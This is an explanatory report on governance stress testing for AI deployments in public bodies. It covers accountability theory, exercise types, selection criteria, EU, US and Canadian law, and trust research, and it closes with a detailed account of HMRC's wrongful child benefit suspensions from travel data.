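# Governance stress testing for AI deployments in public institutions

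## What a governance stress test of an AI deployment is

A governance stress test is a structured test of whether an institution's people and rules can still oversee, stop, correct and answer for an AI system when something goes wrong. Testers invent a plausible failure, present it to the staff who run the system or check it against the written rules those staff work under, and record how far the response gets before it breaks down. Each test concerns one deployment, meaning an AI system that a particular institution uses, or is about to use, for a particular task. Public bodies have a special reason to run these tests because someone who loses a benefit or a tax refund to a faulty decision cannot switch to another provider.

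In a governance stress test, testers invent a fault in an AI deployment and work through how the institution would respond if it were real. For example, a benefits agency might use a model to pick out claimants who may have moved abroad, and automatically stop their payments after ten days. The testers suppose that a faulty data feed has put several hundred people on the list who never left the country, similar to a mistake HM Revenue and Customs, the UK tax authority, made in its child benefit checks. They ask who would notice, and whether it would be from a dashboard, a rise in phone calls or a newspaper story. They ask who could suspend the process that day without waiting for a committee or the supplier. They also ask who would restore the payments, find the people who never complained and deal with rent missed in the meantime, and who would explain the episode afterwards to a body with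 the power to act.

### Accountability, oversight and correction

That duty to explain is the core of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, says the word is so overused that it resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposes a narrower meaning, which is the relevant one here. Accountability is a relationship between an actor, which is an official or organisation, and a forum, which can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

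Each part of that definition can be missing while the others are in place. An agency that publishes its model's error rate is transparent, but no particular forum has to read the figure or ask about it. An agency that consults claimants' groups before launch has let them participate, but accountability in Bovens's sense concerns conduct that has already happened. Scholars disagree about whether the last part, consequences, is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is merely handing over information. The forum need not impose the penalty itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no formal power to punish, but can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister. The stricter view is more useful for a stress test because a manager who answers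 "we would report it to the board" then has to say what the board could do next.

An accountability gap is a point at which nobody has the authority, criteria, procedure or duty needed to make a decision, correct it or answer for it. A gap can exist even where a role has been assigned. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) found that for every gap in authority, university rules named a role without giving it adequate criteria or a process for deciding.

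Oversight means noticing that an AI system is going wrong and being able to intervene, while correction means stopping the harm, reversing the wrong decisions, and telling and compensating the people affected. An institution can be good at one and very bad at the other, and both can fail even when the model works exactly as designed.

Suppose the benefits model works as its developers promised, and nine in ten of the people it lists have left the country. The developers assumed that a caseworker would check every name, but the agency is short of staff and has reduced the check to a click. Its dashboard tracks only the model's accuracy, which stays on target every month. One in ten listed claimants wrongly loses an income, and nobody is responsible for counting them. Further testing of the model would not find this failure of oversight.

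Now suppose a caseworker spots the pattern on the first morning and her manager switches the process off by noon. Oversight has worked, but the payment software cannot reinstate claimants in bulk, so each must appeal separately. The letters explaining how to appeal have gone to the foreign addresses that the claimants supposedly moved to, and the agency has no legal power to compensate anyone for a late payment. The opposite is just as possible. Claimants who appeal may win quickly while the system keeps harming other claimants because nobody adds up the appeals.

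### Where the idea comes from

Engineers used stress tests long before governments did. Van Loo, in *Stress Testing Governance*, dates them to the sixteenth century, when builders wanted to know whether a structure would survive a storm or an earthquake. Loading the structure showed them its weak points and made them think about collapses that people prefer not to imagine. Andersen, Lunkeit and colleagues, in *Stress-testing EU policies*, point to a second origin in the war games that armies have played since the mid-nineteenth century, at first with figurines on tables or real troops in the field.

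The 2008 financial crisis made the term "stress test" familiar in government. In February 2009 the US Treasury Secretary, Timothy Geithner, announced that banks would undergo a "comprehensive stress test", and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required annual tests for the largest ones. The core of a bank test is a computer simulation. The regulator assumes, for example, that unemployment reaches 13 percent and the stock market falls to half its value, then calculates whether the bank would still have the funds to operate. Regulators have since found other uses for the technique. *Using stress testing in the policy process* (Budnik, 2022) describes how the European Central Bank uses it to study how trouble spreads between banks and other financial institutions, and to set the capital buffers that banks must hold.

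Little of this arithmetic carries over to a benefits agency. A bank's resilience depends largely on one quantity, its capital, and even for banks the predictions can be poor. Andersen and colleagues cite work by the economist Kupiec, who ran three econometric models on American banks and compared the forecasts with what happened after 2008. The number of predicted failures varied dramatically with the choice of model, and most of the banks predicted to fail did not. Andersen and colleagues concluded that such quantitative methods would not be adequate on their own for legislation. The structure of the test does carry over to an agency. Testers can apply a severe hypothetical to a real institution and examine where it fails.

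Regulators stress-test banks but face no such test themselves. Rory Van Loo, an American law professor, addressed this gap in 2022 by proposing that the law treat stress tests as a tool for holding government agencies to account. He starts from the psychological finding that people judge an event likely if they can easily recall an example, which leads them to neglect rare disasters. Near misses can make this worse. NASA scientists watched foam break off the space shuttle's fuel tank on several launches and took each safe return as reassurance, until foam punctured *Columbia*'s wing in 2003 and seven people died. A simulated crisis is meant to give people the experience of a disaster without the deaths. The same bias could arise in the benefits agency, where staff might take a small batch of wrongful suspensions that a caseworker quietly reversed as proof that the safeguards work.

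American agencies already ran such simulations, but Van Loo found them inadequate. In 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought together about three hundred officials to rehearse a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans. It had postponed the exercise for more than five years and cut several of the proposed scenarios. Hurricane Katrina struck the next year, before the agency could use the final report. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services spent eight months on Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated a pandemic infecting 110 million Americans. It exposed shortages of ventilators and other supplies, but it did not cover whether the country could expand testing for the virus, and the failure to do so was one of the worst of early 2020. The findings stayed in an unpublished draft until someone leaked it during the real pandemic.

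Van Loo drew four criticisms from cases like these. Agencies take part only if they choose to, keep the results to themselves, plan for the last crisis, and avoid judging their own performance. For example, both exercises treated the harm as a fixed input, so participants didn't learn how many lives a better decision would have saved. To address these problems, he proposes that Congress mandate tests where the benefits justify the cost, and that outsiders help design and evaluate them, perhaps from within the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The scenarios would be more imaginative, and the results would include the consequences of being unprepared. Van Loo presents all this as working hypotheses, since disasters are too rare for statistics to show what a better test would have prevented.

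Policy analysts, meanwhile, had been testing plans rather than organisations. They often call the method wind-tunnelling, after the way engineers test aircraft. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a handbook for British officials, sets out a version for up to sixteen people that takes about two hours. Small groups each imagine living in a different future and mark every policy option as robust, redundant or in need of modification. They may not change the future to make a policy they like work. The handbook describes a single workshop as "a rough and ready process".

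The European Parliament's research service adapted the approach to legislation. Fernandes and Heflich (2022), in *How to stress-test EU policies*, give the example of asking whether EU law on legal migration would still work if the internet failed. Andersen and colleagues, who did the research behind that study, found no existing model that the Parliament could adopt, so they built one and tried it on three policy areas. In one trial, they tested the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, against a large-scale cyber-attack and against worldwide flooding. Such exercises examine how well a law would work if the world changed, whereas a governance stress test of a deployment assumes that the world stays much the same and one system misbehaves.

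### The forms a test can take

The cheapest form is a document test, which needs no participants. An analyst takes a scenario and tries to trace a route from the failure to an accountable response, using only the institution's policies, contracts and delegations of authority. This reveals missing powers, contradictory rules and procedures that never reach a response, but not how staff behave in practice. The analyst will miss any informal arrangement that fills a gap in the rules, and won't see whether staff ignore a rule that looks excellent on paper.

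The terms for exercises that involve people come from emergency planning. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* divides them into discussion-based exercises, in which participants talk, and operations-based exercises, in which they act. The main discussion-based form is the tabletop exercise, where participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds. The scenario stays fixed in a basic tabletop, while in a more advanced one the facilitator adds new information, called injects, that requires further decisions. An inject might be a message that a claimant's landlord has begun eviction proceedings. Health services have long used tabletops, and *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes them as fairly easy to organise, low in pressure and good at bringing separate organisations together. A tabletop is well suited to discovering, for example,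 that the head of operations and the head of IT each believe the other can switch the system off. Its weakness is that participants only describe what they would do. If someone says they would ring the supplier's emergency line but doesn't ring it, nobody learns that the number is out of date.

A drill closes that gap. It tests one function, usually within one organisation. For example, the duty manager actually suspends a test copy of the system while a colleague times her. This reveals problems such as expired passwords and missing permissions. FEMA's guidance requires clear procedures before any drill, so an agency that hasn't decided who may stop its system isn't ready for one. A successful drill also doesn't show whether the rest of the agency would know what to do once the system was off.

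Functional exercises test how the parts of an organisation work together. Managers work in real time, from their own posts, while a team of simulators sends them invented events. In the benefits case, the operations manager, the lawyers, the press office and the supplier would spend a day handling complaints, a reporter's questions and a minister's request for figures. The agency would learn whether information reaches the person who must decide, and how long it takes. The exercise would not test whether frontline staff could reinstate several hundred payments by Friday, because functional exercises usually only simulate the movement of people and resources.

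Only a full-scale exercise tests that. Several organisations take part at every level and carry out the work as though the incident were real. For the agency, this might mean caseworkers restoring dummy accounts, callers with scripts ringing the helpline, and an appeals body receiving mock cases. This is the most realistic form of exercise and by far the most expensive, and with a live payment system, someone could stop a real payment by mistake. It also tests only one failure on one day, with staff who know that it is an exercise.

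According to Skryabina and colleagues, NHS England requires hospitals to run a communication exercise every six months, a desktop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years, which gives some idea of the relative burden of each. Their review of earlier research, all of it from emergency response, also found that practice under pressure had exposed errors that discussion and ordinary work had missed. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) advises building up to more complex exercises over several years, though not necessarily in strict order. For an AI deployment, there is a good case for running a drill earlier than that order suggests. If a procedure for stopping the system already exists, drilling it takes an afternoon and may be more useful than a long discussion of who would use it.

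### What it is not

Institutions that use AI may already commission several kinds of scrutiny, and a governance stress test is easily confused with them.

In model red-teaming, specialists try to make a model produce harmful or wrong outputs. In the benefits case, they might show that a false address history leads to a wrong output, but they would not find out who at the agency would act on that finding. British defence planners also use "red teaming" for ways of challenging a decision before anyone commits to it, which is much closer to a stress test.

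An audit compares a system or an organisation with a standard, using evidence of how it has been run. Van Loo points out that regulatory inspections check compliance with existing rules, and so miss problems the rule-makers failed to foresee. The same applies to audits. An agency can satisfy an auditor by appointing a responsible officer and then fail a stress test because the officer has no power to stop anything.

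An impact assessment, usually done before launch, identifies who the system might harm and which safeguards should protect them. A stress test examines how those safeguards would work under strain. If one safeguard is human review of every suspension, the testers can ask what happens on a day with nine hundred suspensions and two reviewers.

The difference between a stress test and a forecast matters most when interpreting the results. Van Loo compares risk forecasts to a cardiologist's blood tests and stress tests to the treadmill: both are informative, but only the treadmill shows how the heart behaves under strain. Testers likewise use a scenario to see how a deployment would hold up under particular conditions, without predicting that those conditions will occur. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, offers British departments five possible futures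 for testing their policies, states that they are not predictions and does not assess their likelihood. An official therefore cannot dismiss an unwelcome finding because the scenario is improbable, and the testers cannot present a poor result as evidence that the failure will happen. Likelihood becomes relevant later, when the agency cannot afford every repair and has to choose among them.

### An unsettled label

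"Governance stress test" has no standard definition, and people use the phrase for different activities. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) applies the language of stress-testing to war games about treaties and regulations. It is the programme entry for a session hosted by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and organised by Bath Spa University and a group called Auracelle AI Governance Labs. The organisers want to know whether a treaty clause or regulatory provision holds when adversaries push against it and coalitions break up. They distinguish this from tabletop exercises, which they say rehearse operational decisions. In FEMA's terms, their method would probably count as a game, a simulation that often pits two or more teams against each other. The phrase "governance stress test" may therefore cover both a negotiator playing a hostile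 state and a benefits manager looking for an AI system's off switch, although the negotiator's game will not show whether the manager can find the switch.

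## Choosing which deployment to test and when

A large public body may run dozens of AI systems but have the staff to stress-test only a few each year. The sensible way to choose is by how much harm a failure would do and how hard that harm would be to undo. The sophistication of the technology matters much less. For example, a crude rule that stops people's housing support is a higher priority for testing than an advanced model that drafts meeting minutes.

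### Five selection criteria

The most important criterion is how much the system can affect someone's income, liberty or health, which depends on what people do with its output. A chatbot that gives out office opening hours can do little damage, but a claimant can lose her benefit if the same chatbot tells her the wrong appeal deadline. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) retells the case of a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. The state used an algorithm to recalculate her home care and cut it from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation.

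The number of people a deployment affects is best considered together with how quickly it affects them. A deployment that can do harm before anyone would normally notice should be tested sooner. Suppose the benefits model wrongly lists 30 people every working day, and managers see a complaints report every 20 working days. By the first report, the model has wrongly listed 600 people. If payments stop ten working days after listing, 300 of them have already lost their income.

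Reversing a decision may not reverse the harm. Longoni and colleagues also draw on a *Time* report about a Michigan couple whom an automated system wrongly accused of unemployment fraud. The state fined them $10,000 and seized their tax refunds three years in a row. They lost their van and filed for bankruptcy. Michigan later dropped the charges and repaid them $6,000. Canada's federal rules take reversibility into account by grading automated systems on four levels, from those with brief, reversible effects to those with permanent ones.

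Dependence on a vendor affects whether the institution can act. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, note that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs make it hard for a government to take the task back. Testers can quickly check whether the agency could suspend the system, read its logs and return to manual work without the vendor's help. Outsourcing may also weaken the pressure to fix problems. In a Dutch survey experiment, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found that citizens assigned more responsibility for algorithmic discrimination when the algorithm was developed in-house than when it was outsourced.

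The table applies the criteria to three invented deployments.

| Criterion | Model that suspends benefits | Risk score for pre-trial detention | Chatbot for general enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the person | Loss of income | Loss of liberty | Usually slight |
| People wrongly affected | Hundreds a month | A few a month | Thousands a month |
| Time before harm | Ten days | Hours | Varies with the question |
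| Reversibility | Back pay is possible, but an eviction may be final | Release is possible, but a lost job may be gone | Easy, unless a deadline has passed |
| Vendor dependence | Only the supplier can reinstate payments in bulk | Judges can decide without the score | Staff can take it offline |

It is better to rank deployments by severity first and use the other criteria to choose among those of similar severity. If the institution instead scored each row and added up the scores, the chatbot's thousands of users could rank it above the detention score. Ranking by severity puts both the detention score and the benefits model ahead of the chatbot. Of those two, the benefits model has the stronger case for being tested first, because its errors are numerous and the agency cannot repair them alone.

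### Moments that call for a test

The best time for a first test is before launch, ideally before the institution signs the contract. A document test might then show that only the supplier can suspend the system, while the institution can still negotiate for that power. Once the system is running, gaining that power may require a contract variation and a fee.

A successful pilot is weak evidence that oversight will work at full scale. Pilots tend to have attentive staff and few cases, so reviewers have more time for each case than they will later. When a pilot expands, managers may also be tempted to remove steps that slow the process down, as HM Revenue and Customs did before its child benefit errors. The agency should therefore test the process it is about to run, with the expected number of cases and reviewers.

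A change of model or vendor can undo arrangements that worked before. The new model may make mistakes that the existing dashboard doesn't track. A new vendor brings new contacts, permissions and logs, so the emergency number in the procedure may still be the old vendor's. Vendors can also update a model without the institution noticing, so the institution can reliably test after changes only if the contract requires the vendor to give notice. A full exercise after every minor update would be wasteful, but it is reasonable to run one after any change to who the system affects, what it does automatically, who can stop it or how staff would detect an error.

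Removing a human check calls for a test because the person doing it may also catch problems it wasn't designed to find. A caseworker who confirms addresses may be the only person who notices that half of today's list comes from one postcode. A check can also disappear without a formal decision. Wuttke and colleagues note that a lack of resources, or people's tendency to defer to automated outputs, can make human oversight ineffective even where it formally remains. An agency could set a limit in advance, such as a minimum average review time, and respond to a breach with the same test it would run if it had abolished the check.

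### What the law requires

The European Union has detailed rules for public-sector AI, but the most relevant ones do not apply yet. The AI Act of 2024 classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Suppliers must test such systems before putting them on the market and design them so that a person can interrupt them, for example with a stop button. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before first use, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and set out how it will respond if the risks materialise and how people can complain.

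These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agency that waits for the deadline could therefore run a benefits model for another year without meeting them.

The General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. National law may authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. An agency whose caseworkers approve each suspension with a click may therefore still be subject to the rule. Some member states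 go further in particular sectors. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) describes a binding Spanish policy for the justice system that prohibits automated decisions without human oversight and requires algorithmic audits.

The main US federal policy is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them and maintain human oversight. They must also offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency must stop using a noncompliant system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

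The memorandum does not bind state and local governments, which run many American benefits programmes, but the Constitution does. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before their payments end. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it declined to extend that requirement to disability benefits. The right to a hearing before payments end therefore depends on the programme, whether or not the agency uses AI.

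Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before launch, test for bias and tell people how they can challenge a decision. For the two highest impact levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments must also update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change, which is a natural time to run a new stress test.

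None of these EU, US federal or Canadian instruments requires a governance exercise, so an agency could comply with all of them without anyone practising how to suspend a system or restore a payment. San José, California, is a local exception and requires an exercise every year. Elsewhere, an institution that wants to run one will usually have to justify it on grounds other than compliance.

### Whether failures damage public trust

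A common justification is that a visible AI failure would cost the institution the public's trust. Confidence in government AI is already low. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 35 percent of people across member countries were not confident that it would achieve any of six good outcomes, such as lower costs or fair treatment. Only 37 percent were confident that agencies would keep human oversight of critical decisions. Experiments are needed to show how much AI failures contribute to this low confidence, because the survey figures don't.

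*Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence* (Schiff, Schiff and Pierson) surveyed 1,460 American adults in June 2019 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read a short description of an algorithm that assessed either a child's risk of abuse or a defendant's risk of missing trial. Some descriptions added that the algorithm was biased, that officials could not see how it worked, or that it replaced human contact. A control version mentioned no problem. On a scale from −10 to 10, bias lowered trust by 1.3 points and expected service quality by 1.6 (about a third of a standard deviation). Lack of transparency lowered trust by 0.8 points, and loss of human contact lowered it by a statistically insignificant 0.4. Liberals and conservatives reacted similarly.

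The trust question in that survey was about the algorithm's decisions, so it doesn't show whether people lost trust in the agency. Wuttke and colleagues came closer by asking about the government as a whole. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, who each read three vignettes about tax, welfare and bail. Officials did the work in some vignettes, while AI did it with clear benefits in others. Some of the AI vignettes also included a warning that the government would become dependent on AI, that people could not contest its decisions or that its reasoning was opaque.

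Describing only the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. Each warning more than cancelled the gain, leaving trust lower than when officials did the work. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4 on a 1-to-7 scale. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike irreversible or unaccountable uses of AI, but because no system in the vignettes failed, it is only indirect evidence of how they would react to an incident.

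Longoni and colleagues studied reactions to incidents in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In the basic design, people read that either an algorithm or a person had made errors in a government service, then judged how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to err elsewhere. In a nationally representative American sample of 300, the average likelihood rating was 4.81 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. This seems to be because people think algorithms are all alike. The gap disappeared when participants read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which had little in common.

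An agency could therefore lose applicants because of another agency's mistake. In three of the experiments, people who had read about an algorithmic failure were less willing to apply for a service that used an algorithm than people in the human version were to apply for one run by a person. The differences ranged from about a quarter to half of a standard deviation. But when a person would make the final decision in the second agency, participants expected no more errors than from a person working alone.

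The largest effect needs more caution. In an experiment with 200 people, trust in a second police department averaged 2.52 out of 7 after an algorithmic failure elsewhere and 4.02 after a human one. But the first group rated a department that used an algorithm, while the second rated one that used a person. Everyone read about a failure before giving a rating, so part of the gap may be a dislike of algorithms in child protection, the task in the vignette. In the researchers' analysis, the expectation that the second system would fail too accounted for only 0.36 of the 1.5-point gap.

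Studies differ on whether people blame public bodies less when AI is involved in a decision. Alon-Barkat and colleagues surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands and found that they held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that 1,098 Chinese respondents blamed the authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision, and more when respondents learned how deserving the victims were.

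Some of these differences arise because the studies asked different questions. The blame studies asked people to judge the agency that made the mistake, whereas Longoni and colleagues asked for a prediction about a different system. Someone can reasonably excuse officials who relied on a faulty algorithm and still avoid the next agency that uses an algorithm. The studies also used different baselines. Schiff and colleagues compared flawed AI with AI that had no stated flaw, while the blame studies compared AI failures with human ones. An agency can therefore lose trust after an AI failure even if a human failure would have reduced trust just as much. The contrast between the Dutch and Chinese results is harder to explain, because the studies differed in both the country and the type of harm. People may see discrimination as a choice the organisation must answer for and a miscalculation as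 an accident, but neither experiment tested that.

Vignette surveys are also a poor measure of lasting trust. Participants answer minutes after reading about an agency that has never affected them. They have not missed rent, spent months on an appeal or followed an inquiry in the news, and a general sample includes few of the people most likely to have these experiences.

National polls cover longer periods but cannot isolate the effect of one scandal. In the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* puts trust in politicians at 21 percent. Trust had peaked in 2020, at the start of the pandemic, so the later decline could plausibly have other causes. In Australia, years after the automated debt scheme known as Robodebt ended, 62 percent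 of people trusted public services in 2025, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Headline results*. *The other cost of Robodebt*, an essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities, argues that the scheme damaged trust most among people who depend on welfare, which a national average could easily hide.

There is some evidence on repairing the relationship, mostly from ordinary service failures. Two survey experiments in Döring's *'Explain, but make no excuses'* (2022) found that justifying a failure reduced people's frustration and made them less likely to complain, whereas excuses could make matters worse.

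Research on robots is less directly comparable, and its results are mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites one experiment in which the most effective way to explain a robot's failure was to blame external factors, which is close to the excuses Döring warns public bodies against. None of these experiments measured whether an agency that corrects an AI error within days regains more trust than one that takes months. Until someone measures this, an agency has better reason to choose its tests by the harm claimants would suffer than by how it expects its own reputation to change.

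## Learning from past failures of oversight and correction

Real failures make good material for test scenarios because they record mistakes that institutions have actually made. Copying the story itself is less useful. A university that rehearses a mix-up over airline passengers will probably learn only that it holds no airline data. The reusable part is the sequence of decisions that let an error reach people and stay there, and testers can extract it from an audit or inquiry report by asking five questions:

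- Which check was missing, or who removed it?
- Who had a warning, and what did they do with it?
- Who could have stopped the system?
- How could the people affected object?
- How long did repair take?

Accounts of past failures need enough detail for someone to recreate the failure in another institution. For example, an account should say that temporary staff could not interpret payroll records and that the team therefore dropped the check, rather than only that staff lacked training. A scenario writer can adapt the detailed version because most institutions have a step that only experienced staff can do.

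### The Child Benefit case at HMRC

The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives a recent and unusually detailed account in its investigation *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must normally live in the UK. After approving a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so parents who move abroad without telling it can keep receiving money for years. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using the passenger details that airlines submit before each flight. It hoped to compare these with its list of claimants to find people who had left and not come back.

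This was data matching, not machine learning. A computer compared two sets of records and listed the people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks, without learning from past cases or predicting who was committing fraud. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, made each decision to suspend a payment. The case is still instructive because most of what went wrong happened after the computer had produced its list. An agency that used machine learning to produce the list would still have to decide who checks it, when to stop payments and what to write in the letter. The case is less helpful on problems specific to machine learning, such as a score that nobody can explain, because HMRC's staff could name the trip that had put a family on the list.

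HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024, using a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Both departments knew the travel records were unreliable on their own. The records showed an intention to travel, so someone who missed a flight appeared to have left. The pilot also used no ferry or rail data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to have stayed away. Experienced staff therefore searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that each person was still working in the UK. This check removed 12 percent of the matches. After a few minor exclusions, HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants, asked them to prove they lived in the UK, and found 61 percent ineligible.

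HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance officers for the full rollout too, but they were not available in time. It hired temporary staff, who could not reliably judge whether a payroll record showed genuine UK employment. At a workshop in May 2025, operational, analytical and policy staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. They also gave anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area a form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot. The Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, and HMRC didn't notice until the rollout had begun because the proportion of matches looked normal. Some families came under suspicion over trips made before the child was born.

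The missing payroll check caused only part of the harm. When HMRC later ran a simpler version of the check on the open cases, it cleared 5,327 claimants. HMRC confirmed another 8,829 as eligible by other means, so roughly three in five of the wrongly suspended families might have lost their payments even with the check. The pilot had also suspended 1,411 eligible claimants, nearly four in ten of its enquiries. HMRC never asked people for evidence before stopping their money. A scenario based only on the dropped check would omit this older weakness, which the pilot's good results had made easy to accept.

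HMRC had considered the danger of wrong matches and dismissed it. *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*, from the Belfast investigative news site The Detail, quotes an internal data protection assessment released under freedom of information law. Officials rated the risk that travel data would wrongly flag families as "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of any harm as "minimal". Yet 46 percent of the matches that HMRC investigated in the pilot had involved people who were eligible or whose payroll records placed them in the UK. Officials did not consult claimants or Advice NI, a charity that HMRC funds. The charity says it would have warned them about Northern Ireland, where many people fly home through Dublin and cross the land border, leaving no record of their return. Marks (2026), a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, reports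 that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants in the rollout (90 percent) were eligible.

The rollout began in August 2025 with a few hundred enquiries a week and expanded rapidly from mid-September. By the end of October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, each with an immediate suspension. Claimants' calls rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 1,131 two weeks later. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, but calls also rose as a share of open cases, from 4 percent to 13 percent. It had no targets for claimants' experience that might have alerted it to the problem. The complaints figures it could see covered all of Child Benefit and did not rise.

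HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, when MPs and journalists were also beginning to raise families' cases. The Detail says HMRC changed nothing until the site and the *Guardian* published their findings, while the National Audit Office attributes the change to a rise in calls. These pressures arrived together, so it is hard to say whether the calls alone would have led HMRC to act. A stress test can separate them by giving managers the call figures without the newspaper story.

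Even then the suspensions continued. In the week of 20 October HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week, and it stopped opening new ones only at the end of the month. Nearly a quarter of all the suspensions came from 20 October onwards. The data protection assessment had provided for weekly meetings at which officials could halt the scheme if necessary, but this safeguard could work only if someone at the meetings had the authority to halt it and a reason to do so. HMRC had not appointed a senior responsible owner, the person who answers for a project in British government, and no forum was responsible for approving the move from pilot to rollout. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing, but its remit did not cover how HMRC used the data. HMRC did not have to tell the board about changes made after the pilot, and it did not tell them. The board later told the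 auditors that it would have expected to hear about major changes.

Claimants could object only after their payments had stopped. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a medical summary from a doctor, normally within a month. This evidence was especially hard to provide for people who had never travelled. One woman lost her payments over a flight she had missed because she was in intensive care with sepsis, so she could not produce a return ticket. The data protection assessment relied on appeals to correct mistakes, but under the rollout's procedure claimants could request a formal reconsideration only after HMRC had ended their entitlement, when their payments had already been suspended for weeks.

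HMRC repaired many cases quickly once it changed course. By mid-November it had run the payroll check on all open enquiries, reinstated and backdated payments for those it cleared, and begun accepting confirmation by telephone. Of the cases it confirmed as eligible, it had completed 76 percent by then and 93 percent by the end of December. The auditors credit HMRC with making changes within two to four weeks of problems emerging, but a family whose payments were suspended in early August waited closer to three months for those changes. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. A stress test should measure response time from the first wrongful suspension, because measuring from when managers notice the problem would favor institutions that notice late.

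By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC cites the low total as a sign that claimants' experience was not so bad. This is weak evidence, because to get compensation people had to show financial loss or distress, and those who had just fought to recover their benefit may not have wanted to start another claim.

### How many families HMRC wrongly suspended

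Published counts of the eligible families vary widely. BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'* gives HMRC's first figure, about 3,600 by the end of October 2025, or 15 percent of those suspended. The count rose to almost 15,000 a month later. By the end of December it exceeded 17,000, or 71 percent, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. In March 2026 HMRC revised the count down to 13,700; the corrected figure for December is 12,800. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the letter announcing the revision, attributes the earlier figures to a recording error in which HMRC included people it had screened but never placed under enquiry.

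The National Audit Office used the corrected data and found that HMRC had confirmed 14,156 of the 23,794 claimants (59 percent) as eligible by April 2026. Marks put the number at about 14,400 by 27 July. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants. That figure seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared, although they had lost their payments too.

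The 59 percent could be too high, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably allowed some ineligible claimants through. It could also be too low, because some people recorded as ineligible may just not have replied. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that in January 2026 HMRC had 5,600 open cases in which people had not responded and were deemed to have left the country. The number recorded as ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February. Some of these people will have emigrated, but others may not have replied because they were ill, had moved house or were put off by the 73 questions.

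In mid-November 2025, HMRC told the Cabinet Office that it still expected about 64 percent of cases to be ineligible, a rate close to the pilot's. But the pilot had used experienced staff and a payroll check that the rollout lacked. Officials were judging the rollout by the pilot's results, and their records did not yet show how wrong they were.

### The relaunch and Parliament's response

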